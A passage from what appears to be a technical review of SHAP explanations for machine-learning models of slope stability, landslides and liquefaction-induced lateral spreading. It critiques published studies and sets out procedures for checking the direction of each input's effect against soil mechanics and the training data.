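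The open-pit study uses a single value across the whole mine for rainfall erosivity (the capacity of rain to erode soil), so interventional SHAP assigns that input a value of zero.

Water may rank last among the 627 cases because its values cover a limited range, or because this database shares the faulty ru values in the 627-row table of Ma and colleagues. Readers cannot tell which from the ranking alone, so a paper should report each input's range and distribution beside its rank and, for water, the number of slopes with ru above zero.

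### Road embankments

Djabri simulated embankments 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 m high in GeoStudio, with up to four berms, which are level steps in the slope face. The simulations combine 12 fill soils with three foundation soils. The fill's cohesion ranges from 2 to 40 kPa, its friction angle from 25° to 40° and its unit weight from 18 to 23 kN/m³. Every embankment carries the same 14 kPa traffic load, and pore pressure is not an input, so SHAP values cannot show the effect of either. The thesis reports 1,176 simulations, but its counts for the five heights add up to 1,236.

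The model combines the predictions of XGBoost, a random forest, a neural network and support vector regression. The thesis reports a root-mean-square error of 0.020 in FS on test embankments, but it also reports errors of 0.45 to 0.52 for three ranges of FS that together cover every embankment. The overall error cannot be smaller than the errors in all three ranges, so either at least one set of figures is wrong or they describe different predictions. Until this is resolved, the SHAP explanation of the model deserves less confidence.

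The ranking of the inputs is also hard to interpret, because the 12 fills are fixed combinations of properties. For example, a cohesion of 25 kPa occurs only with a friction angle of 30° and a unit weight of 20.5 kN/m³. A model can use unit weight as easily as cohesion to distinguish that fill from the others. This may be why unit weight ranks above friction angle here but not in the studies of real slopes.

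The same problem is worse for the foundation. Five columns describe it, but their values occur in only three combinations, so SHAP may divide one effect among five inputs. Adding the five SHAP values for each embankment before taking the absolute value would rank the foundation more fairly.

Even so, SHAP values near zero for the foundation are surprising. Djabri reports that the critical slip surfaces of the 24 m and 30 m embankments pass deep into the foundation and that the foundation's strength governs their stability. At a normal stress of 42 kPa, the three foundation soils have almost the same strength, because those with more cohesion have less friction. At 300 kPa, roughly the weight of 15 m of fill, their strengths range from 139 to 262 kPa, a difference large enough that it should affect FS.

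Averaging may hide part of the foundation's effect, because embankments of 18 m or less make up about 70% of the listed simulations and their slip surfaces stay mostly within the fill. A separate ranking for the 30 m embankments would show whether the foundation inputs matter to the model's predictions at that height. Without it, an engineer should not use the overall ranking to justify cutting back on foundation investigation for a high embankment.

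### Seepage under dams and levees

Dams and levees can also fail without a slide, through piping. Water seeping underneath comes up on the downstream side, and if it rises strongly enough, it carries soil grains away and opens a channel back under the structure. Engineers assess the danger with the exit gradient, the loss of hydraulic head per metre of flow where the water leaves the ground. An upward gradient of about 1 is enough to lift grains of ordinary sand.

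Rath and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict the exit gradient from 8,000 simulations in MODFLOW, a groundwater program. They varied the head difference across the structure, its width, the depth of the cut-off wall that blocks seepage underneath, the thickness of the aquifer, the length of the riverbed and the anisotropy of the ground. Anisotropy means that water flows more easily in one direction, usually horizontally, because soil settles in layers. R² on the test data was 0.88, so the typical error was about 35% of the standard deviation of the exit gradients.

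In the SHAP analysis, anisotropy and the ratio of wall depth to aquifer thickness were the most important inputs. The ratio keeps the joint effect of the two lengths in one column.

The more useful result is that anisotropy dominates when the cut-off wall is shallow compared with the width of the structure, an interaction that a bar chart of averages would not show. The value of measuring anisotropy therefore depends on the design.

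### Rainfall

The SAFE-LAND simulations model rain infiltration with a seepage analysis and then calculate FS by the Morgenstern-Price method. They cover storms with return periods of 30, 200 and 500 years and a case without rain, using three soil permeabilities and up to three initial water tables. Pistolesi and colleagues give the size of the dataset as 16,019 in one place and about 23,500 in another. Their counts for the separate conditions support the larger figure.

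In their beeswarm plots, the initial water table ranks third of the four inputs in five models and last in XGBoost, which does not support their claim that it is the dominant influence on FS when the soil drains. Undrained strength ranks first in every model except one, probably because the slopes with high undrained strength include many of the very large FS values.

None of the FS models includes rainfall among its four inputs, because the selection procedure adds inputs one at a time according to how much they improve the predictions, and it did not select rainfall. SHAP therefore cannot show how much a storm lowers FS, although the project is about landslides caused by rain.

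Other models in the project predict the final depth of the water table, and most of these include rainfall as an input. Rainfall ranks last of four inputs in five models and third in the sixth. These ranks reveal little about the effect of the storm itself, as one waterfall plot shows. The water table starts 10 m deep, 200 mm of rain falls on permeable soil, and the random forest predicts a final depth of 6.24 m. For a slope without rain, it predicts no change in depth, so the storm apparently raised the water table by almost 4 m. The SHAP value for rainfall is only −0.66 m because three of the four rainfall scenarios include a storm, and the base value already reflects them. Using only the simulations without rain as reference data would give a better measure of the storm's effect.

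### Regional landslide maps

Regional models predict where landslides occur from maps of terrain, geology, vegetation and rainfall, usually without measured soil strengths. Al-Najjar and colleagues tested whether adding a calculated FS improves such a model. They trained one random forest on 38 inputs for part of Bhutan and another on the same inputs plus an FS from TRIGRS, a program that calculates how infiltrating rain affects shallow slope stability across a map grid.

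Precision, the share of predicted landslides that were real, rose from 0.85 to 0.95. Recall, the share of real landslides that the model found, fell from 0.70 to 0.69, and overall accuracy rose from 0.91 to 0.92. FS became one of the more important inputs, but altitude remained the most important.

These results need some caution, partly because the paper also refers to using FS to select the landslide and non-landslide points for training. If FS helped to choose the points, it would also help to predict them, and its importance would be partly circular. Vegetation has a similar problem. One of the leading inputs is a satellite measure of vegetation from 2018, but the landslides date from 1998 to 2015, so it may detect the bare scars they left.

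Slope angle did not stand out in either model. Al-Najjar and colleagues suggest that altitude and other terrain measures carry much of the same information. By contrast, *Interpretability of Statistical, Machine Learning, and Deep Learning Models* (2024) found that slope and rainfall intensity were important across several types of model in the Three Gorges area of China.

*Enhancing landslide susceptibility predictions with XGBoost and SHAP* lists distance from roads first among the key factors in two districts of the Indian Himalaya, followed by elevation, rainfall and slope. Road cuts do destabilise hillsides, but people are also more likely to record a landslide that blocks a road than one on a remote slope. The SHAP values would look the same in either case, but only destabilisation would justify spending money on the road cuts.

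## Checking the direction of each effect against soil mechanics

A correct ranking of the inputs does not imply that their directions are correct. *φ-Table* (2025), in which φ stands for a SHAP value, tested this on artificial data where the role of every input was known. In all 100 repetitions, a linear fit recovered the correct sign for every input whose effect was steadily upward or downward. Many other inputs with high mean absolute SHAP values had no clear direction.

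Soil mechanics predicts whether each of the six usual slope inputs raises or lowers stability, so an engineer can compare these predictions with the SHAP values. Lin and colleagues did this for their XGBoost model, and one input had the opposite effect to the one predicted.

### The comparison with GeoStudio

The model learned from 107 real slopes and misclassified two of the 22 test slopes. Both were probably failed slopes that the model classified as stable, which is the more dangerous mistake, although the paper describes them as stable slopes classified as unstable. According to the paper's error rates, the model correctly classified every slope in the positive class and wrongly put two others in that class. The positive class is probably "stable", because the paper's description of its weakest model fits only that reading.

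For comparison with soil mechanics, Lin and colleagues calculated FS using the Morgenstern-Price method in GeoStudio. They started from a slope with every input at its median: γ = 20 kN/m³, c = 20 kPa, φ = 29°, β = 31°, H = 37 m and ru = 0.2. They then moved one input at a time from its lowest to its highest recorded value in ten equal steps, keeping the others at their medians.

SHAP and GeoStudio ranked the inputs in the same order and agreed on the direction of five effects. Stability rose with cohesion and friction angle, and fell with slope angle, height and ru. This agreement gives some support to the SHAP results, because the model had learned from field outcomes and not from GeoStudio. When unit weight increased, however, its SHAP values rose but the factor of safety in GeoStudio fell.

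### Changing one input at a time

The GeoStudio calculation is a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. According to *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020), the advantage of this method is that any change in the output must come from the input that changed, at least near the starting point. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) calls it the simplest and most common method, but criticises it for missing interactions between inputs.

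*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) illustrates the problem of varying one input at a time by using a cube whose sides are the ranges of three inputs. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the cube's faces but never its corners. All the points lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and with six inputs the equivalent ball fills only 8% of the cube's volume. According to the paper, the method is therefore adequate only for a model known to be linear.

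FS is not a linear function of its inputs, and the effect of γ depends on the cohesion. In the long-slope formula, with the median slope angle and a slip surface 10 m deep, raising γ from 20 to 22 kN/m³ at constant ru lowers FS by 0.02 when the cohesion is 20 kPa and by 0.31 when it is 300 kPa. An analysis that starts only from the median slope gives the smaller figure.

The remedy is to repeat the calculation from many starting points. Each of the 107 slopes takes one run with its original inputs and one more for each of its six inputs, with that input changed slightly, for a total of 749 runs. Lin and colleagues had already done the 107 runs with the original inputs for another part of their study.

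### When heavier soil makes a slope more stable

Lin and colleagues argue that heavier soil must be less stable because it increases the sliding force. But it also adds friction, and to see which effect is larger, one can write the long-slope formula with the water pressure u in place of ru, as Tawfiq does in lecture notes on slope stability:

FS = c/(γz sinβ cosβ) + (tanφ/tanβ)(1 − u/(γz cos²β))

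Since tanβ cos²β equals sinβ cosβ, multiplying out the second term gives

FS = tanφ/tanβ + (c − u tanφ)/(γz sinβ cosβ)

Unit weight now appears only in the denominator of the last fraction, so heavier soil brings that fraction closer to zero. This lowers FS if c is larger than u tanφ, because the fraction is then positive. If u tanφ, the frictional strength lost to water pressure, is larger than c, the fraction is negative and heavier soil raises FS.

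In the slope from the worked example (β = 30°, z = 3 m, c = 6 kPa, φ = 30°, ru = 0.3), u is 18 kPa and u tanφ is 10.4 kPa, which exceeds the cohesion. Raising γ from 20 to 22 kN/m³ can then move FS either way:

| What happens to the other properties | FS at γ = 20 | FS at γ = 22 |
|---|---|---|
| ru stays at 0.3 | 0.831 | 0.810 |
| Water pressure stays at 18 kPa | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| ru stays at 0.3, and φ rises to 33° because the heavier soil is denser | 0.831 | 0.885 |

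The first two rows differ because keeping ru at 0.3 while the soil gets heavier raises the water pressure from 18 to 19.8 kPa. Something like this happens in wet fill during construction, when each new layer raises the pressure of the water below. In a natural slope, heavier soil does not raise the water table.

In the third row, strength changes along with weight, as it often does in real soil. An increase of only 0.9° in the friction angle cancels the loss in the first row.

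The same algebra applies to a uniform load on the surface, which adds to γz without changing u. *Effect of Woody Vegetation Removal on the Hydrology and Stability of Slopes* (2018) notes that even a dense forest weighs very little compared with the soil, and that its weight can sometimes be beneficial.

In a dry slope the pore pressure u is zero, so a higher unit weight γ cannot make the slope more stable. Teodoru and colleagues simulated only dry slopes, so if SHAP values for a surrogate trained on those slopes rose with γ, an engineer would know without further calculation that something was wrong.

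### The direction to expect from the XGBoost model

Lin and colleagues described water in GeoStudio by the pore-pressure ratio ru, and this choice largely determined the direction they found for the effect of unit weight γ. With their median values and a slip surface 10 m deep, the long-slope FS falls from 1.05 to 0.83 as γ rises from 12 to 28.4 kN/m³ at a constant ru of 0.2. If the water pressure stays at 40 kPa instead, FS rises slightly, from 0.88 to 0.90. For slip surfaces shallower than about 9 m, FS would fall in both cases because cohesion outweighs the effect of the water.

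Seequent's *Pore-Water Pressures Defined using Ru*, an example from the maker of GeoStudio, describes the pore-pressure ratio ru as a crude way to represent groundwater and notes that the option remains in the software for legacy reasons. In the example, ru varies from −1.14 to +0.54 along one slip surface. Replacing the water table with the average ru, 0.273, lowers that surface's FS from 1.424 to 1.315.

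For this comparison, though, we should expect the direction GeoStudio gives, because the XGBoost model also has ru as an input. Increasing γ in the model leaves ru unchanged, so predicted stability should fall, or stay the same in soil without cohesion.

At constant ru, unit weight (γ) and slope height (H) act through the ratio γH/c, so both must push FS in the same direction. The SHAP values of Lin and colleagues fell with height but rose with unit weight, which confirms that the model departs from the mechanics.

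### Whether SHAP misjudged the relation

Lin and colleagues attribute SHAP's supposedly wrong result for unit weight to errors in the data and current AI's lack of common sense. Their follow-up experiments suggest that the data matter and that SHAP did not cause the problem.

They first enlarged the dataset to 449 real slopes, and the relation between γ and its SHAP values disappeared. They attribute this to noise and outliers in the larger set, but it is just as possible that the rising trend in the smaller set was due to chance.

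When the model was retrained on the outcomes GeoStudio calculated for the original 107 slopes, the SHAP values for γ fell slowly as γ rose, which is the expected direction. Only the outcomes had changed, so the earlier direction came from the field outcomes and what the model learned from them, rather than from SHAP.

A model trained on field data can reverse the direction of an effect when it lacks an important input. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues demonstrate this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP documentation, with 10,000 simulated customers of a subscription service. They trained XGBoost to predict who would renew, and the SHAP values correctly showed that the model predicted a higher chance of renewal for customers who reported more bugs. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running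 into one makes renewal less likely. But customers who need the product use it more, report more bugs and renew more often, and the model had no input for need.

Unit weight could be correlated with stability without causing it. The heaviest materials in a slope dataset are often rock or very dense soil, which may be stronger than their recorded cohesion and friction angle suggest. A model would then be right to predict that slopes in these materials stand more often, but this would not show that adding weight makes a slope safer.

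An input can also act as a proxy for other inputs in the model. In the same simulation, advertising had no effect on renewal, but it was correlated with two inputs that did affect renewal, and XGBoost used it as a summary of both. Such proxy effects cannot fully explain the result for unit weight, because the correlations among the six inputs did not change when Lin and colleagues replaced the outcomes.

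Simulated slopes can avoid correlations between inputs. *Automated slope stability assessment using modified Morgenstern-Price method and machine learning integration*, for example, varies each input independently within a set range, so unit weight does not predict strength.

Training only on calculated outcomes, as Lin and colleagues recommend, discards the information in field records that the calculation doesn't capture. Pei, Qiu and Shen (2023), in *Applying Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning to Slope Stability Prediction*, kept the recorded outcomes and added soil mechanics to the model in three ways, including a penalty during training for predictions that conflict with it. In five-fold cross-validation, all three did better than models trained on the data alone and better than the mechanical formulas alone.

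### When a rising plot hides a falling prediction

The first model also may not have predicted greater stability for heavier soil. Lin and colleagues inferred the direction from a dependence plot, and such a plot can rise while the prediction falls.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model of heart disease. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, the SHAP value for age rose with age, but raising only that patient's age lowered the predicted risk. This can happen because changing the age can also change the SHAP values of the other inputs, which a plot of the SHAP value for age against age leaves out. The plot matches the change in the prediction exactly only if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions of one input each.

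The long-slope formula can produce the same effect. Take three dry slopes with β = 30° and z = 3 m, using the first as the reference:

| Slope | γ (kN/m³) | c (kPa) | SHAP value of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Clay | 20 | 40 | −0.24 |
| Gravel | 22 | 0 | −0.07 |

Raising the unit weight (γ) of the clay from 20 to 22 kN/m³ lowers its FS by 0.14, while the same change to the gravel has no effect. The SHAP value of γ is less negative for the gravel, which is heavier than the clay, because unit weight matters less in soil without cohesion, not because heavier soil is safer.

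Günther and colleagues propose a check that needs only the model. For every case in a neighbourhood, they vary one input, keep the others fixed and record how the prediction changes. They draw the largest and smallest changes on the dependence plot as an envelope. If the envelope is wide, readers can learn little from the plot about how the prediction responds to that input. Testing eleven values of γ for each of the 107 slopes takes 1,177 predictions, which a tree ensemble makes in seconds. Lin and colleagues do not report such a check, so readers cannot tell from their plot how the model's prediction changes as the soil gets heavier.

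### What a zero crossing marks

The next table sets the zero crossings that Lin and colleagues treat as critical values beside the critical values they found in GeoStudio:

| Input | Median in the data | Crossing, field outcomes | Crossing, calculated outcomes | GeoStudio's critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 20 kPa | 30 kPa | 18 kPa | 20 kPa |
| φ | 29° | 24° | 28° | 26° |
| β | 31° | 42° | 32° | 34° |
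| H | 37 m | 20 m | 30 m | 28 m |
| ru | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

They regard the agreement between the last two columns as evidence that calculated outcomes give more accurate critical values. But the critical friction angle is no more accurate, since both crossings are 2° from GeoStudio's value.

The crossings depend on the reference data, as in the earlier example of dry slopes that differ only in cohesion. Most crossings for the calculated outcomes are close to the medians.

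GeoStudio's values also depend on the medians, because every calculation started from the median slope. If that slope has an FS near 1, a small change in any influential input is enough to bring the FS to 1. Two quantities with different meanings can therefore agree just because both depend on the same medians.

GeoStudio's critical values also cannot all correspond to an FS of 1. The median slope's friction angle is above its critical value and its ru is below its critical value, so its FS should be more than 1. But its height of 37 m is above the critical height of 28 m, so its FS should be less than 1.

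A critical value in the mechanical sense is specific to one slope. To reach an FS of 1, the slope in the worked example needs a cohesion of 10.4 kPa when ru is 0.3, 3.5 kPa when ru is 0.1, and none when it is dry. A designer who applied the 18 kPa crossing to all three cases would reject some stable slopes. For a slope with a steeper face or weaker friction, 18 kPa could be far too low.

The input value at which a SHAP value crosses zero also depends on the scale of the model's output. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines a classifier that adds two inputs in log-odds. When both inputs are at their averages, their SHAP values are zero if the output is in log-odds, but positive if the output is a probability and the average log-odds favour the outcome. An analyst who treats zero crossings as critical values would therefore report different values for the same model after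 switching from log-odds to probability.

The point where the curve bends is more informative than the point where it crosses zero, because changing the base value shifts the whole curve up or down, which moves the crossing but not the bend. In a mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues found that the SHAP values for systolic blood pressure turned upward between 120 and 140 mmHg, where medical research had already found that risk increases.

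### A procedure for checking directions

The engineer should write down the expected directions before looking at any plots, because it is easy to find a physical reason for almost any trend afterwards. For a uniform slope, they are:

| Input that rises | Expected change in FS, other inputs fixed | Where there should be no effect |
|---|---|---|
| c | Rises | |
| φ | Rises | |
| β | Falls | |
| H, at constant ru | Falls | Soil without cohesion |
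| ru | Falls | Clay with φ = 0 |
| γ, at constant ru | Falls | Soil without cohesion |
| γ, at constant water pressure | Rises if u tanφ exceeds c, otherwise falls | u tanφ equal to c |

The row that applies to unit weight (γ) depends on the model's inputs. If they include the pore-pressure ratio ru, the engineer should expect the factor of safety to fall as γ rises. If they include the water pressure or the depth of the water table instead, the direction varies from slope to slope, and a monotone constraint on γ would be a mistake. The long-slope formula is unreliable for checking the effect of slope angle (β) above 45°, because its cohesion term starts to rise again with β, so steep slopes need a solver.

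The check then has five steps:

1. Establish which outcome counts as positive. If the study does not say, the direction for cohesion settles it.
2. Compare each dependence plot with the table, and mark every input whose trend is flat or reversed.
3. Vary each marked input in the model, one slope at a time, and count the slopes for which the prediction moves the wrong way. A tree ensemble often gives no change at all for a small step, which is not an error, so the steps should be large enough to cross several thresholds.
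4. Choose several of the slopes that moved the wrong way and make the same change in a stability solver, keeping fixed whatever the model keeps fixed. For a model with ru, this means letting the water pressure rise with the weight of the soil.
5. If the solver moves in the same direction as the model, correct the table. If it moves in the opposite direction, treat the trend as a fault in the model or its data, and do not use it to choose a design.

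The ratio γH/c provides a further test that needs no solver. Doubling both c and H for a uniform slope, with the other inputs unchanged, leaves this ratio the same, so the model's prediction should barely change. The test can expose a model that gets the direction of every effect right but their relative sizes wrong, for example by responding strongly to cohesion and hardly at all to height.

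## Tracing an implausible effect back to the training data

When a model trained on field records responds to an input in the wrong direction, the engineer has no solver to rerun and has to look for the cause in the records. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024) do this in *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, using a model that predicts where the ground slid towards rivers in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand.

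### Lateral spreading and the Christchurch records

Earthquake shaking can raise the water pressure in loose, saturated sand faster than the water can drain. When that pressure approaches the normal stress, sand without cohesion loses nearly all its strength, which is called liquefaction. If the ground slopes gently or ends at a free face such as a river bank, it can then move sideways, which is called lateral spreading. Engineers often describe the strength of the shaking by the peak ground acceleration (PGA), the ground's highest acceleration, as a fraction of the acceleration of gravity, g. If the soil, groundwater and terrain stay the same, a higher PGA should make lateral spreading more likely.

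The magnitude 6.2 earthquake of 22 February 2011 caused extensive lateral spreading along Christchurch's Avon River. *Liquefaction-Induced Horizontal Displacements from the Canterbury Earthquake Sequence in New Zealand* (Rathje, Secara and colleagues, 2017) measured the movement by comparing satellite images taken on different dates, a method accurate for movements as small as 0.2 to 0.3 m. *An exploration of the use of machine learning to predict lateral spreading* (Durante and Rathje, 2021) trained models on more than 7,300 such observations, all from one earthquake and one geological setting.

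Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje used 6,505 sites that also had soil tests. They counted a site as spreading if it had moved more than 0.3 m, and 42% of the sites met that threshold. Their first XGBoost model has five inputs: PGA, depth to groundwater, distance from the river, ground elevation and slope. It classified 84.2% of 975 test sites correctly, missing 87 of the 420 that had spread and raising 67 false alarms. Predicting "no spreading" for every test site would have been correct 57% of the time.

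The sites were split at random into training and test sets, so many test sites are probably close to training sites. The 84.2% therefore measures how well the model interpolates between known sites in this earthquake. It is weak evidence of how well the model would predict for another river or a stronger earthquake.

### The input that ranked first

The SHAP values are in log-odds of spreading, so a positive value raises the predicted risk. Distance to the river and groundwater depth had the expected effects. Sites within 175 m of the river received more than +2 for distance, those beyond 1.71 km received less than −2, and shallow groundwater raised the predicted risk.

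PGA had the highest mean absolute SHAP value, 0.84, but strong shaking often pushed the model towards predicting no spreading. At one site, a PGA of 0.376 g had a SHAP value of +1.29, while at another, a PGA of 0.532 g had a value of −2.05. The model classified both sites correctly, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

At the second site the model predicted a 22.8% probability of spreading, or −1.22 in log-odds. The base value and the four inputs other than shaking add up to +0.83, or a probability of 70%. The model therefore classified the site as safe only because strong shaking lowered the predicted probability.

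A dependence plot can slope the wrong way even when the predictions do not, as the heart-disease example showed. But for a similar model trained on the Christchurch data, *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* later proved that raising PGA alone can lower the predicted risk. This error would have the worst consequences in planning for a stronger earthquake. PGA in these data reaches only about 0.57 g, and a tree ensemble does not extrapolate, so an engineer who entered 0.7 g would get the same prediction as for the strongest shaking in the data, which the model tends to associate with lower risk.

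### Counting the training cases

Hsiao and colleagues went back to the training data and counted how many sites had spread at different levels of shaking. Colouring the PGA dependence plot by elevation had separated high ground from low ground at intermediate PGA, so they counted those groups separately:

| Training sites | Share that spread |
|---|---|
| All | 42% |
| PGA 0.37–0.375 g | 46% |
| PGA 0.43–0.47 g, elevation above 3 m | 77% |
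| PGA 0.43–0.47 g, elevation below 3 m | 44% |
| PGA 0.47–0.50 g, elevation above 4 m | 16% |
| PGA 0.47–0.50 g, elevation below 4 m | 58% |
| PGA above 0.52 g | 17% |

The paper attributes the negative SHAP values to the fact that 83% of the sites above 0.52 g had not spread. The numbers support this explanation, because a drop from 42% to 17% in the share of sites that spread lowers the log-odds by about 1.3, more than half of the −2.05 SHAP value.

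The paper explains the positive values at low PGA in the same way, but the share of weakly shaken sites that spread, 46%, is too low to explain them on its own. It is only about 0.2 above the average in log-odds, far less than +1.29, so other inputs must be involved. One may be distance from the river, since fewer than 17.5% of the training sites more than 2 km away had spread. If most of the weakly shaken sites are that far away, 46% is unusually high for them, by about 1.4 in log-odds. The model may be using low PGA to identify distant sites that spread for some other reason.

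The strongly shaken group is also small, with at most about 143 of the 5,204 training sites. The paper's figure of 119 sites could be the whole group or only the sites that did not spread.

### Mapping the odd cases

The PGA values are estimates based on recording stations and a ground-motion model, not measurements at each site, so neighbouring sites have nearly the same PGA. In data from a single earthquake, a narrow range of PGA can therefore correspond to a few districts on the map. A tree that splits on PGA can pick out such a district, and SHAP then attributes to PGA the effects of whatever else the sites there have in common (confounding by location).

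In *On the Use of Machine Learning Techniques to Predict Lateral Spreading Displacement*, Rathje and Durante (2020) left PGA out of an earlier Christchurch model because it varied so little across the area that it could give misleading results.

Hsiao and colleagues mapped two groups of sites. The first had a PGA of 0.47 to 0.50 g and an elevation above 4 m. Few of these sites spread, which the paper attributes to their higher ground and greater distance from the river. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since elevation and distance were already inputs and the model could have used them instead of PGA.

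Some strongly shaken sites do not fit that explanation. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, by the same three researchers, reports 35 training sites with a PGA above 0.51 g and groundwater less than 1.2 m deep, of which only two spread. Another site had a PGA of 0.52 g and was 90 m from the river, yet it did not spread. The paper's boosted model predicted this correctly, but only because it gave the combination of strong shaking and a nearby river a score of −3.7. The paper suggests that a missing factor such as soil type kept these sites in place.

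The second group had a PGA of 0.43 to 0.47 g and an elevation above 3 m. According to the satellite images, 77% of these sites had spread. The field records for the same area, which rely on visible cracks, list "minor liquefaction with no apparent lateral movement". Hsiao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different ways of measuring movement and conclude that it explains the high SHAP values there.

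It is not clear which record is right. Rathje and colleagues found that the satellite measurements generally agreed well with field surveys of movement, with some differences because the two methods measure movement at different spatial scales. A block of ground might move without cracking much, or the image comparison might be wrong in this area. Test accuracy cannot settle the question because the test labels come from the same images, so any prediction that reproduces an error in the labels is counted as correct.

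The paper does not report correcting these labels and retraining the model, so its explanation of the PGA pattern is a reasonable hypothesis that still needs testing.

### A distance to the wrong river

Mapping the model's errors revealed a simpler fault. In one part of the city, the model identified only a quarter of the test sites where the ground had spread. One site there had moved 0.388 m, but the model gave it a 15.9% probability of spreading. The waterfall plot shows that the site's recorded distance from the river, 2,104 m, lowered the prediction with a contribution of −1.6.

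That distance is to the Avon, but the missed sites follow the Shirley Stream, a smaller watercourse that Hsiao and colleagues had not included when they calculated distances. The Avon is an unlikely cause of movement so far away. *Assessment of Empirical Lateral Spreading Displacement Models* reports that spreading extended between 100 m and a little over 600 m inland in four areas along the river. Without the −1.6, the model's total for the site would be close to zero, which corresponds to even odds, so the correct, shorter distance would probably have changed the classification.

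The obvious fix is to measure distance to the nearest watercourse of any size, but Hsiao and colleagues point out that spreading was rare along other small creeks, so a model that treated every creek like the Avon might raise false alarms. The model might also need bank height or channel size as an input.

This repair would probably not solve the PGA problem. The later paper on boosted models measures distance to the Avon or its tributaries, but high PGA still often lowers the predicted likelihood of spreading in its random forest, XGBoost and unmodified boosted models.

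### A site just below the threshold

Another site had moved 0.259 m, so its label was "no spreading", but the model gave it a 76.6% probability of spreading. The explanation is sensible, with the river 465 m away (+0.62) and the groundwater 1.8 m deep (+0.61) both raising the prediction. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the label is ambiguous because the movement is close to the 0.3 m threshold. With a threshold of 0.25 m, the prediction would have been correct.

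They are right about the label, but a sensible explanation is not evidence that the ground spread. The same doubt applies to correct predictions near the threshold, which nobody has a reason to re-examine. It would be fairer to recalculate the accuracy without any site that moved between, say, 0.2 and 0.4 m. If most of the errors disappear, the threshold is causing them. Training a model to predict the amount of movement would avoid the threshold.

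### Adding soil tests

Soil type was the most obvious missing input, and Christchurch has thousands of cone penetration tests (CPTs), in which a machine pushes a steel cone into the ground and records the resistance at each depth. Engineers use the readings to calculate a normalised cone resistance, which is high in dense sand, and a soil behaviour type index, which is low in sand and high in clay. Loose sand liquefies more easily than dense sand or clay.

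Hsiao and colleagues trained a second model with four more inputs: the median and standard deviation of each quantity over the 4 m below the water table. Test accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.8%, a difference of 14 of the 975 test sites, which is too few to show that the soil data made the model worse. PGA still ranked first and showed the same implausible pattern.

The new inputs did change individual explanations, as two sites show:

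| | Site 17,049 | Site 5,252 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the Avon | 1 km | 99 m |
| Soil, according to the CPT | Dense sand | Clayey |
| What happened | No spreading | Spreading |
| First model | Spreading (wrong) | Spreading (right) |
| Second model | No spreading (right) | No spreading (wrong) |
| SHAP value, soil type index | −0.56 | −0.80 |
| SHAP value, cone resistance | −0.35 | −0.55 |

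An engineer would accept both of the second model's explanations, since dense sand and clay should both resist liquefaction, but one of the predictions they explain was wrong. The median over 4 m may have hidden a thin layer of loose sand, or the bank may have moved for another reason.

The two soil measurements are also strongly correlated, because clay has a high type index and a low cone resistance. At site 5,252 they together contributed −1.35. A third model dropped both cone-resistance inputs and the slope. In that model, the type index alone contributed −0.69 at this site, the contribution from the nearby river outweighed it, and the prediction was correct again. The third model's test accuracy was 85.5%, with 13 more sites classified correctly than in the first model.

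But the third model also has an implausible effect. At site 17,049, the low soil type index had a SHAP value of −1.8, which means that sand pushed the prediction strongly away from spreading. This works in Christchurch because the sandiest soils in the data are also dense. Hsiao and colleagues warn that the model depends on this correlation and may not transfer to other places. On a river with loose, clean sand, it could classify the most dangerous ground as safe.

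Other studies of the same earthquake differ on how much soil tests help. Rathje and Durante's earlier model improved from 88% to 91% with CPT data, while Durante and Rathje found a benefit only for movements of more than 1 m. Hsiao, Rathje and Kumar (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of CPT in Lateral Spreading Prediction Using Explainable AI*, used a neural network to compress each 200-point soil profile into ten numbers. On a smaller set of 3,364 sites, accuracy was 79% without soil data, 82% with the simple medians and standard deviations, and 83% with the ten numbers. These gains are small enough to depend on which sites are in the test set.

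### What came from SHAP and what came from the site

A table of spreading against PGA would have shown, without SHAP, that strongly shaken sites seldom spread. SHAP added evidence that the model relied on this pattern even though elevation and distance were also inputs. It also showed how much the pattern mattered at a single site and identified distance as the main reason the model missed the site near the Shirley Stream.

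The rest of the diagnosis needed knowledge from outside the model's inputs. Soil dynamics gives the expected direction of PGA's effect, but nothing in the inputs could have revealed the Shirley Stream or the conflicting field records.

The same investigation works for a slope model:

1. Find the range of the input where the dependence plot goes the wrong way. Colour the plot by each of the other inputs to see whether one of them separates the dots.
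2. Count the training cases in that range and the share that failed. Compare this share with the overall share in log-odds. If the difference is much smaller than the SHAP values, the input is probably acting together with others.
3. Map the cases. If a case-history database has no coordinates, group the rows by source paper and look for blocks of nearly identical soil properties, which often come from one site.
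4. Look for anything else that the cases share, such as a correlated input, a missing one or a different way of recording failure. Compare the labels with an independent record if one exists.
5. Correct the fault, retrain the model and draw the plot again. If the odd region remains, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

Correcting the labels cannot fix every problem with data from a single earthquake, because the data still won't show how the same ground responds to much stronger shaking. The options are then to add records from other earthquakes, leave PGA out, or use the model only to fill gaps in the map of the 2011 damage.

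## Testing whether the explanation is stable across methods, models and samples

A published SHAP ranking usually comes from one method, applied to one model, trained on one set of slopes. If another method, an equally accurate model or a slightly different set of slopes would reverse the ranking, an engineer should not base a decision on it. Changing the method, model and set of slopes one at a time tests whether the ranking is stable.

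### Other explanation methods

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the trained model's predictions near one slope. Chen and Fan (2024), in *Interpretability of Statistical, Machine Learning, and Deep Learning Models for Landslide Susceptibility*, write the quantity that LIME minimises as

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

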